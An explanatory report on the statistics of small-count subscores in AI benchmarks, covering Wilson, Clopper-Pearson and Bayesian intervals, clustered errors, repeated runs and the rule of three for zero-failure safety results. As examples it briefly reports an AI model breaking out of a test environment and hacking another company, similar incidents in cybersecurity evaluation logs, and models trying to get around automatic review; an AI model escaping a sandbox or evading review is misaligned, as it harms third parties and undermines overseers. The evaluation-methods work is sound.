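# Reliability of small-count subscores in AI evaluation suites

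## What are small-count subscores, and where do they come from?

An AI evaluation suite is a collection of tasks that developers and researchers use to test AI models. Most suites give each model a total score and a set of subscores, each computed on one category of tasks, such as a school subject, a difficulty tier, an occupation, or a type of harm. A subscore is small-count if its category has few tasks or if the thing being counted, such as a dangerous action, happened only a few times. People use subscores to claim that one model is better at chemistry than another, or that a model is safe in one area and unsafe in another, but a small count may be too small to support such a claim.

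Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) shows how few questions a subscore can rest on. It has 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 specialists in 50 countries, which its makers sorted into eight subject categories. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) took the 513 multiple-choice questions that need no image and kept the 29 language models that had answered nearly all of them. They then dropped 85 questions that every one of these models got wrong, since such questions cannot tell models apart. Of the remaining 428 questions, 78 are in mathematics and 71 in humanities and social science, but only 26 are in physics, 22 in chemistry and 18 in engineering.

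The engineering subscore is based on 18 questions, so each is worth 5.6 percentage points. Engineering was the hardest category, with models averaging 13%, or between two and three correct answers. Some of those were probably lucky guesses, since the questions offer between 2 and 21 options. The average in the easiest category, humanities and social science, was 19%, so one more lucky guess in engineering would raise a model's subscore by almost the difference between the two averages.

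### Few items and few events

The tasks or questions in a suite are called its items. A subscore is usually a proportion, which can be small-count in two ways. The denominator can be small because there are few items, as in HLE's engineering subscore. The numerator can also be small, when the event of interest occurs in only a handful of many attempts.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, produced a clear example in July 2026. Soon after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another company, Anthropic searched the logs of its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. It found three among 141,006 runs, where a run is one attempt by a model at one item (quoted in Willison, 2026). The three incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

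The sample of 141,006 runs is large, but any statement about how often models do this, which models do it, or in what sort of task rests on only six runs. If the four runs against one organisation are one event, repeated because of the same faulty set-up, then the count is three and the estimated rate drops from 4.3 to 2.1 per 100,000 runs.

A subscore can also rest on few events when the suite is of ordinary size. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, in which experts compare a model's deliverable (a report, a spreadsheet, a set of slides) with one made by a human professional. Other experts rated how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were and marked roughly 3% as catastrophic, a label for failures like a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation of fraud. The main comparison used 220 tasks with three attempts at each, or 660 deliverables.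 Even if GPT-5 had lost every comparison, 3% would be at most about 20 deliverables. The suite covers 44 occupations, so a catastrophic-failure rate for each occupation would rest on less than one event on average.

### Why suites produce them

The most obvious reason for small counts is cost, because good items in specialist fields need specialists to write, check and often grade them. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) give the example of CUAD, a test of contract understanding. Law students labelled 510 documents and experienced attorneys reviewed the labels, at an estimated cost of around $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a document. The documents cover 25 contract types, an average of about 20 per type.

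GDPval takes even more work to run. Its task writers had 14 years of experience on average, and each task went through about five human reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, with at least 30 per occupation, but human grading covered only 220 of them, or five per occupation, because each comparison took a grader over an hour. With three attempts per task and three graders per attempt, one model needs 1,980 comparisons on those 220 tasks alone. Patwardhan and colleagues still publish win rates by occupation, and note that some are consistently low while others are near parity with the human experts.

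*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value of AI per unit of energy, bases its results on the 220 tasks and introduces a companion set of 83 more. The companion set adds 36 occupations, so it averages at most 2.3 tasks per new occupation. It is meant to broaden coverage, and on a fixed budget, covering more occupations leaves fewer tasks for each.

Hard tiers are small for a related reason. Few people can write the problems, and writing each one takes a long time. Problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics from the research organisation Epoch AI, typically take a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take several days. Bowyer and colleagues describe the benchmark as around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. It was smaller at first. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists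 180 problems in the November 2024 version and 290 in the February 2025 version. With either total, the average category has about a dozen problems or fewer.

FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, is a separate set of problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 correction addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it fixed 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Two of these are public, and Epoch AI scores models on the other 41. A faulty problem also affects scores more in a small set. In January 2026, Epoch AI adjusted the scores of several leading models after finding faults in just two Tier 4 problems, a grader error in one and an error in the statement of the other.

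A large suite can still have small categories if its designers divide it finely. AIR-Bench 2024 (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models refuse risky requests. Its categories are drawn from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, and they form a hierarchy with 4 broad classes at the top and 314 specific risks at the bottom. The suite has 5,694 prompts, an average of more than 1,400 per class but only about 18 per risk. Zeng and colleagues also draw conclusions about individual risks. They report that many models seldom refuse to write hate speech about occupation or genetic information, though they mostly refuse when the subject is age.

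The 18 prompts in a typical category contain only about six different requests, each worded three ways. The team wrote 5 to 10 base prompts for each risk, then had a language model rephrase each one in an uncommon dialect and again with an appeal to authority. A model that refuses the plain version will often refuse the other two, in which case the 18 prompts provide less information than 18 unrelated ones would.

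Small numerators arise separately, because dangerous behaviour is rare, at least in models whose developers have trained them to avoid it. A developer who halves the rate of some failure through better training also halves the number of cases available for estimating the new rate.

The table lists the item counts. The last column shows how much a category's score changes when one item flips from wrong to right.

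| Suite | Items | Divided into | Items in a category | One item is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, analysed multiple-choice set | 428 | 8 subjects | 18 in engineering | 5.6 points |
| GDPval, human-graded set | 220 | 44 occupations | 5 | 20 points |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 314 risks | about 18 on average | about 5.5 points |
| FrontierMath, early version | about 300 | 23 categories | about 13 on average, fewer than 3 in some | about 8 points, and at least 50 in the smallest |
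| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected private set | 41 | a single tier | 41 | 2.4 points |

### How common subscores are

Many other benchmarks also report results by category. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, up to 2024. Twenty-nine expert reviewers used a questionnaire to record, among other things, whether each article gave scores for specific subsets of the task, for example by difficulty. The published codebook lists 363 "yes" entries and 91 "no" entries, so about 80% are "yes". The share of benchmarks is only approximately the same, because there are nine more entries than articles.

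Far fewer of the reviewed benchmarks, only 16.0%, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even if all of those also reported subscores, that leaves about 64% of the reviewed benchmarks reporting subscores with no statistical treatment of any result, and the true share is probably higher.

The decimals in both figures overstate their precision. When a second reviewer recoded 46 of the papers, agreement across the categorical questions averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, the gap between 80% and 16% is far too wide for coding errors to explain.

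Some of the pressure to report subscores comes from advice on benchmark design. Bean and colleagues recommend that a benchmark whose subject has several components should measure each one separately, because a single number for "reasoning" doesn't show what a model can and cannot do. That seems right, but it means drawing more scores from the same number of items. Their checklist also includes reporting and justifying the sample size, and the questionnaire's example of a note worth recording about a dataset is that the test set for some subcategories is very small.

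### The basic terms

A few statistical terms recur in any discussion of such scores, and the 18 engineering questions can illustrate most of them.

An **item** is one question or task, such as the HLE question that asks for the standard pitch accent of the Japanese word for "younger brother". A **run** is one attempt by a model at one item. Sharma and colleagues gave each model one run per item, so each model's number of runs equals the number of items. But in GDPval, five items in an occupation, with three runs each, make 15 runs.

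A **binomial count** is the number of successes in a fixed number of independent attempts that all have the same chance of success. Suppose a model has a one-in-three chance of answering any engineering question correctly. On 18 questions it will get 6 right on average, but it will get exactly 6 only about 20% of the time. It will get between 4 and 8 right about 79% of the time, so its subscore can easily be as low as 22% or as high as 44% with no change in the model.

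The **standard error** puts a number on this scatter. It is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, if one could draw the sample again and again. For a proportion *p* on *n* items the usual formula is

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

With *p* = 1/3 and *n* = 18, the standard error is 11.1 percentage points. With the same *p* and all 428 items, it would be 2.3 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many items, which is why precise scores in every category require so many items.

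A **confidence interval** is a range calculated from the standard error. A 95% interval comes from a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook version extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, so 6 right answers out of 18 give an interval from about 12% to 55%. This is only a rough guide, since Bowyer and colleagues find that the textbook interval captures the true value less than 95% of the time when there are few items.

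The formula also shows why few items and few events cause different problems. When events are rare, *p*(1 − *p*) is almost equal to *p*, so the standard error divided by *p* is about 1/√*x*, where *x* is the number of events, and does not depend on the number of runs. For Anthropic's six runs, the standard error of the rate is under two thousandths of a percentage point, but it is also 41% of the rate, or 58% if one counts three incidents. A hundred thousand further runs with no incident would lower the estimated rate but would not change that percentage. So a score on few items is uncertain by many points, while a rate from few events may be close to zero with near certainty and still be wrong by a factor of two.

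*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two meanings of "the true value" of a score. **Benchmark accuracy** is a model's expected score on exactly the items in the test. **Generalized accuracy** is its expected score on the wider population of similar items, of which the test is a sample. Running a model a thousand times on each of the 18 engineering questions would measure its benchmark accuracy almost perfectly, but its generalized accuracy in engineering would still have to be estimated from only 18 questions.

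Intervals for generalized accuracy are therefore wider, and NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on this one. How much wider the intervals are depends on the items. NIST's summary of the report compares two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, an older reasoning suite, on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One task consists of word problems about small tables, and the models tended to get the same question consistently right or consistently wrong. The other asks whether an argument is logically valid, and the models' answers to the same question varied more from run to run. Extra runs help more on the second task because more of its noise comes from this variation. On the first, a repeated run mostly reproduces the previous one, so only new items would help. Most readers of a subscore care about generalized accuracy. An employer who looks up GDPval's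 win rate for an occupation, for example, wants to know about the work in that occupation, not just five tasks from it.

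## How uncertain is a score from a few dozen items or fewer?

The textbook interval, which gives 12% to 55% for 6 right answers out of 18, comes from the central limit theorem. According to the theorem, the average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, whatever the individual scores look like. A normal curve has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. So in about 95% of repeated samples, the observed score *p* should land within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true score, θ. An interval that reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side of *p* then contains θ equally often:

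*p* ± 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

This formula treats the score as normally distributed, although a score on 15 items can take only 16 values. It also calculates the standard error from *p*, although the true standard error depends on the unknown θ. Neither approximation matters much with thousands of items. With 15 items, *p* can be far from θ, and then the interval has the wrong centre and the wrong width.

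### Where the usual interval fails

If a model gets every item right or every item wrong, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero and so is the width of the interval. Fifteen right answers out of 15 would then mean a true score of exactly 100%, with no uncertainty.

When a score is near 0% or 100%, the usual interval includes impossible scores. With 15 items, this happens whenever a model gets 3 or fewer right, or 12 or more. If a model gets 2 of the 18 engineering questions in Humanity's Last Exam right, the interval runs from −3% to 26%.

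Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from two small tests. The first was a 20-question test in which models had to spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter of the alphabet. The second was the 2025 AIME II, a mathematics competition with 15 problems.

A negative lower limit is easy to spot and cut off at zero, but the interval can also miss the true score without looking odd. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem. On 15 problems it will solve none about 21% of the time, and the interval will then run from 0% to 0%. The interval also misses the true 10% in the rare cases where the model solves six or more, so the "95%" interval contains the true score only 79% of the time. Even for a model with a true score of 50%, where the formula should work best, the interval contains the true score only 88% of the time.

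### Three better intervals

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on problems from one calendar quarter of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. If that means it solved 5 of 15 problems, the standard error is 12.2 points and the usual 95% interval runs from 9.5% to 57.2%.

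**The Wilson interval**, from 1927, keeps θ in the standard error instead of replacing it with *p*. It contains every θ for which the observed score is no more than 1.96 standard errors away, using the standard error that this θ would produce. Finding the limits means solving a quadratic equation, which gives

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ), with *z* = 1.96.

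This interval is centred on the score the model would have with about two more right answers and two more wrong ones, rather than on *p*. For 5 right out of 15, the centre is 36.7% and the interval runs from 15.2% to 58.3%. The interval can't go below 0% or above 100%, and it keeps a sensible width at the extremes. For 15 right out of 15, it runs from 80% to 100%.

**The Clopper-Pearson interval**, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities and no normal curve. For *x* right answers, its lower limit is the θ at which a model would get *x* or more right only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is the θ at which a model would get *x* or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. Both limits are percentiles of a beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1:

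lower limit = 2.5th percentile of Beta(*x*, *n* − *x* + 1)

upper limit = 97.5th percentile of Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x*)

At *x* = 0 the lower limit is 0, and at *x* = *n* the upper limit is 1. For 5 out of 15, the interval runs from 11.8% to 61.6%. The method guarantees coverage of at least 95% for independent items, but its intervals are often wider than necessary.

**The Beta-posterior interval** is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what one believes about θ before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. If every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the updated distribution, or posterior, is

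Beta( 1 + *x*, 1 + *n* − *x* )

and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For 5 out of 15, the posterior is Beta(6, 11) and the interval is 15.2% to 58.7%. Statisticians call this a credible interval. Given the prior, θ has a 95% probability of lying inside it, which is how many people wrongly read a confidence interval.

The table compares the four methods. The last two columns show how often each interval would contain the true score on 15 independent items, calculated exactly from the binomial distribution.

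| Method | Interval for 5 of 15 | Coverage if the true score is 10% | Coverage if the true score is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 9.5% to 57.2% | 79% | 88% |
| Wilson | 15.2% to 58.3% | 94% | 96% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 11.8% to 61.6% | 99% | 96% |
| Beta posterior | 15.2% to 58.7% | 94% | 96% |

Every interval in the table is more than 40 points wide, so no method makes a score from 15 items informative. For a model that scores 50%, the Wilson interval extends 26 points to each side with 10 items, 17 with 30 items, 10 with 100 and 3 with 1,000.

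The choice of interval method can still change a conclusion. Experts surveyed by FRI gave a median forecast of 14% for the best score in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI took GPT-5.2's score of 33% as a sign that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The forecast was about the score itself, so the result counts even if luck contributed to it. It is weaker evidence of the model's ability, because a true score of 14% falls just outside the Wilson and Beta intervals but inside the other two, and a model with that true score would solve 5 or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time.

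With a few dozen more items, the methods give much closer answers. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems in an older version of that tier. The usual interval is 18.1% to 44.4%, and the Wilson interval is 19.9% to 45.3%. Splitting the problems makes the uncertainty large again. The model solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI held back, which gives Wilson intervals of 8% to 36% and 30% to 70%. Epoch AI correctly concluded that there was no evidence of over-fitting, which would have led to a better score on the problems OpenAI had access to. But with intervals this wide, a modest advantage on those problems could easily go unnoticed.

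### How the methods perform in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated benchmarks, where the true score is known. They drew 100 true scores uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 datasets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They then built intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how often the intervals at each level contained the true score. Five repetitions with different random seeds gave almost identical results.

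The usual interval contained the true score less often than it should, especially in the smallest datasets. Even with 100 items, the 95% interval missed the true score 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The Wilson and Beta intervals contained the true score about as often as they should at every dataset size. They were also narrower than usual intervals that contained the true score equally often.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, did no better than the usual interval. It draws *n* items at random from the *n* observed ones, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. It repeats this thousands of times (10,000 in these simulations) and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. But resampling can only reuse results already in the sample, so if a model got all 15 items right, every resample also scores 100% and the interval again has zero width.

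The simulations favour the Beta interval somewhat, because the true scores came from the same flat distribution that the interval assumes as its prior. A Bayesian interval then has the right coverage on average by construction. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so its good performance is more informative. Bowyer and colleagues also ran the test with true scores concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%, while keeping the flat prior. The Beta intervals were then too wide, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of items grew. Their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the usual interval.

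For right-or-wrong items, the Wilson interval is a sensible default, and the Beta interval is about as good. Clopper-Pearson suits cases where coverage below 95% would be worse than a wide interval. None of the three formulas applies directly to subscores that are not simple averages of right and wrong answers, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated F1, and a Bayesian interval again had close to its stated coverage while the bootstrap fell short.

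### Items that come in groups

All four formulas assume that items are independent, which fails when several items share a source. Examples are questions about the same passage of text, translations of the same problem, and rewordings of the same request. A model that finds the passage hard will tend to do badly on all its questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes correcting for this with clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences:

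clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*) )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the scores on two different items in the same group, and *s̄* is the overall average. The sum runs over all such pairs, counting each pair in both orders. If answers to items in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

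Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. That means about nine times the variance, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, it rose by only 10%.

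Grouping matters at least as much for a small subscore. A typical AIR-Bench 2024 category has 18 prompts, made from six requests each worded three ways. Suppose a model refuses two of the six requests, however they are worded. Its refusal rate is 33%, with a standard error of 11.1 points under the ordinary formula and 19.2 points under the clustered one. The Wilson interval for 6 of 18 is 16% to 56%, but since only the six requests are independent, the interval should be calculated for 2 of 6, which gives 10% to 70%.

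The clustered formula still relies on the central limit theorem, so it needs a large number of groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks in which each group of items had its own accuracy, which varied around the model's overall accuracy. On small datasets, neither the ordinary nor the clustered interval reached its stated coverage. Only a Bayesian interval that accounted for the groups reached it at every dataset size.

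To compute that interval, one draws 10,000 random combinations of an overall accuracy and a degree of scatter between groups, then weights each combination by how well it predicts the observed number of right answers in every group. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted accuracies. The calculation takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary processor.

A similar problem arises when two models are compared on the same items. Most analysts would compute the difference on each item and apply the usual formula to the differences. In the simulations, the two models had randomly chosen accuracies and tended to find the same items hard. With few items, all the non-Bayesian intervals contained the true difference much less often than their stated level. One reason is that if two models happen to agree on all 15 items, every difference is zero, and the formula gives a difference of zero with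 no uncertainty.

When the two models had the same true accuracy, though, the usual paired interval performed about as well as the Bayesian one. It performed increasingly worse than the Bayesian interval as the true difference grew.

In both the grouped and the paired simulations, the Bayesian method assumed the same kind of process that generated the data. Real items may cluster in other ways, so the method's advantage could be smaller on real benchmarks. Even so, the usual interval did poorly under ordinary conditions.

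### When is the usual interval good enough?

Miller recommends the usual interval, but he bases his case on the central limit theorem, which he applies to evaluations with "a large number of questions". Bowyer and colleagues wrote their paper partly in reply to him, but this limit makes their disagreement smaller than it seems. Miller's formulas are simple and handle partial credit, grouped items and comparisons between models in the same way. He wants developers to print the standard error and the number of questions next to every score. He also recommends that new tests include at least 1,000 questions, so that they can detect a difference of about three points between models.

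Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual interval works well with thousands of items. Like Miller, they treat the items as a sample from a larger population and want the analysis to account for groups of items and for models answering the same items. Neither paper recommends the bootstrap for ordinary scores. Miller considers it unnecessary when the central limit theorem applies, and Bowyer and colleagues find that it fails in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

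Miller and Bowyer and colleagues disagree about smaller tests. HumanEval, a coding test that Miller uses as an example, has 164 questions. For a model that gets 137 right, the usual interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%, a difference too small to matter for most purposes. But no fixed number of items is always enough, because the number needed depends on the model's true success rate. A model with a true success rate of 1% will fail every item on a 100-item test 37% of the time, and the usual interval will then have zero width. For this reason, Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a minimum number of items.

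Bowyer and colleagues have the better argument for small-count subscores. A category with 18 items does not meet Miller's own condition of a large number of questions, however large the whole suite is. Bowyer and colleagues point out that items from different sub-tasks don't follow the same distribution, so each sub-task needs its own interval, based on the number of items in it. The Wilson interval also takes no extra work and gives nearly the same answer as the usual interval when *n* is large, so an analyst who always uses it for right-or-wrong items never has to decide whether *n* is large enough.

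### Why more runs cannot replace more items

When *n* is small, running a model many times on the same items often costs less than writing new ones, but it reduces only part of the uncertainty.

A model's score varies with the choice of items and, on the same item, from run to run. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026) lists several causes of the variation between runs, including the random sampling of a model's words, small hardware differences and randomness in the environment in which an agent works. If *n* is the number of items and *K* the number of runs on each, then

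variance of the score = (between-item variance) / *n* + (within-item variance) / (*nK*)

The between-item variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs from item to item. The within-item variance measures how much its results vary on the same item, averaged over items. Only the within-item part shrinks as *K* grows.

A model that scores 50% on a category of 10 items could have a between-item variance of 0.15 and a within-item variance of 0.10. With one run per item, the variance of the score is 0.015 + 0.010 = 0.025, and its square root, the standard error, is 15.8 percentage points. Ten runs per item reduce the standard error to 12.6 points, but no number of runs can reduce it below 12.2.

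Running the model once on 16 different items would give a standard error of 12.5 points, slightly lower than 100 runs on 10 items would give. One run on each of 17 items would give a lower standard error than any number of runs on 10.

Repeated runs help more in Miller's example where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. The within-item variance is then twice the between-item variance, so two runs per item cut the total variance by a third compared with one run, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. A few runs per item are therefore often worthwhile, but after that the money is better spent on new items.

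The most serious mistake is to treat all the runs as independent. In the 10-item example, the ordinary formula would give a standard error of 5 points for 100 runs with 50 successes, but the true figure is 12.6. The right method is to average the runs for each item, then divide the standard deviation of the 10 item averages by √10. The same mistake is easy to make with GDPval's human-graded set, which has five tasks per occupation and three attempts at each task. With the same two variances, a win rate for one occupation would have a standard error of 19.1 points, but treating the attempts as 15 independent tasks would give 12.9.

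Language models that judge other models' answers provide evidence that real runs are far from independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had seven open-weight models rate the same 250 items repeatedly. In every setting, repeated ratings of an item were correlated strongly enough to rule out a binomial model that treats each rating as independent. The correlation may differ in size for benchmark answers or other models, but repeating ratings with the same judge still can't replace judging more items.

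Miller advises against reducing variance by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At temperature zero a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the within-item variance almost disappears, but it may move to the between-item variance. In his evenly spread case, suppose each item is a true-or-false question that the model answers with a single word. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it always gets right an item it used to get right 60% of the time and always gets wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. The between-item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single run is 1/4 at either setting, but at temperature zero further runs can no longer reduce it.

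If a model answers in one word without reasoning first, it is better to use the probability the model gives to the right answer as the score for each item. This removes the within-item variance entirely, as averaging an unlimited number of runs would.

Repeated runs also make it harder to choose an interval. Each item's score becomes an average, such as 0.7, rather than simply right or wrong, so the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson formulas no longer apply directly. The Bayesian method for grouped items still applies if one treats each item as a group and its runs as the members. NIST also offers a statistical model that estimates each item's difficulty from the results of many AI models. It can give narrower intervals but requires more assumptions.

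### If only these items matter

Everything so far concerns generalized accuracy. If the target is benchmark accuracy, the choice of items is no longer a source of error. The between-item term drops out:

standard error for benchmark accuracy = √( (within-item variance) / (*nK*) )

In the 10-item example, this error is 10 points with one run per item, 3.2 with ten and 1 with a hundred. For benchmark accuracy, more runs reduce the error as well as more items do, and enough runs can make it as small as one likes. If a model always gives the same answers, one run is enough. A score of 5 out of 15 is then exactly its benchmark accuracy, but its generalized accuracy could still be anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

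NIST finds that the usual interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes variation between items that doesn't matter here. In the example with one run per item, the interval would be based on a standard error of 15.8 points instead of 10. But an evaluator with one run per item can't tell how much of the 15.8 comes from the items and how much from the model's inconsistency. Separating them takes at least two runs per item, and preferably more. Even with three runs, a model with a 90% chance of success on an item will get all three right 73% of the time and look perfectly consistent on that item.

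## What does it show when no failure is observed?

Safety evaluations often end with a count of zero. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) give two examples in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. One study found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini with anti-scheming training. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship model, reports that the model tried to get around an automatic review in 0.0% of samples. Runs without a failure can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. No number of them can prove that the true rate is zero, because that would mean the failure can never happen.

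### The rule of three

Let *p* be the true chance of failure on each run, and assume that the runs are independent. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so

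*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For the 2,800 clean runs of o4-mini, the bound is about 0.11%, or one failure in 935 runs. The 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra gives no bound without the number of samples.

The rule gives a one-sided bound. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is higher, at about 3.7/*n*.

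A Bayesian bound also depends on the prior. If the prior is Beta(*a*, *b*), the posterior after *n* clean runs is Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*), and the 95% upper bound is its 95th percentile. The table shows this bound for three priors. Beta(1, 1) is the flat prior. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another common default and gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. Beta(1, 99) might suit someone who expects a failure rate of about 1% because earlier models failed about that often.

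| Result | Exact bound | Rule of three | Flat prior | Jeffreys prior | Beta(1, 99) prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 13.3% | 9.0% | 2.5% |
| 0 of 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 0.99% | 0.64% | 0.75% |
| 0 of 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.064% | 0.097% |

With 20 runs, the Beta(1, 99) bound comes almost entirely from the prior. By 3,000 runs, it nearly matches the flat-prior bound. But the Jeffreys bound stays about a third lower than the flat-prior bound however many runs there are, because the Jeffreys prior gives more weight to failure rates near zero and more clean runs don't remove that difference. A Bayesian bound on a clean result is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also states the prior.

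### How far should a clean result move belief?

Suppose one person thinks a model never fails in a certain way, and another thinks it fails once in 10,000 runs. They run it 1,000 times and see no failure. This result was certain if the first person is right, and had a probability of 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90.5%, if the second is. It therefore favours "no failures" by a factor of 1/0.905, or 1.105. Someone who began with even odds between the two views should now be 52.5% confident that the model never fails.

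The same 1,000 runs would favour a failure rate of zero over a rate of 1 in 100 by a factor of more than 23,000. So a clean result can be overwhelming evidence against a common failure but almost no evidence against a rare one. It would take about 30,000 clean runs to favour zero over a rate of 1 in 10,000 by a factor of 20.

Developers usually claim that a failure has become rarer, not that it is impossible. Kaur therefore compares two rates above zero: an elevated rate *p*ᵤ and an acceptable rate *p*ₛ, which is *r* times as high. After *n* clean runs, one multiplies the odds that the model has the elevated rate by

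Λ = ( (1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ) )ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated failure rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, observing no failures on AdvBench gives a likelihood ratio of Λ = 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still give the elevated rate a probability of 44%.

Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the furthest that a single result can move the odds within a fixed budget. For a benchmark, the best possible evidence of safety is a clean result on as many items as the budget allows. To bring Λ down to a target τ, such as 0.5 for halving the odds, one needs

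*n* ≥ ln τ / ln( (1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ) ) ≈ −ln τ / ( *p*ᵤ(1 − *r*) )

One can also fix the largest affordable number of runs, *N*, and solve for the rate:

*p*ₘᵢₙ ≈ −ln τ / ( *N*(1 − *r*) )

With a budget of 100,000 runs and *r* = 0.5, a clean result can halve the odds only if the elevated rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, but an evaluator can do this calculation before spending any money on the test.

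The table gives the number of clean runs needed when the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. The last column instead gives the number of runs at which a model with the elevated rate has less than a 5% chance of a clean result.

| Elevated rate | To halve the odds | To cut the odds tenfold | Under 5% chance of a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 2,995 |
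| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 299,572 |

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, a clean result provides about 1.4 times as much evidence, measured in bits. A model with the elevated rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even one failure is fewer than expected and favours the acceptable rate by a factor of 6.8. A clean result favours the acceptable rate by a factor of 13.7. For rare failures, the two results favour different rates. At an elevated rate of 1 in 10,000, one failure favours the elevated rate by a factor of 1.95, while a clean result favours the acceptable rate by a factor of only 1.03.

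### An audit of eight suites

Kaur then checks eight safety suites against these standards. If the true failure rate is 1%, the 5% standard requires 299 items. Seven of the eight suites have that many, but XSTest has only 250. If the true rate is 0.1%, none of them is large enough. A model with that rate would show no failures 73% of the time on StrongREJECT (313 prompts), 59% on AdvBench, and 12% on the largest suite, a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench.

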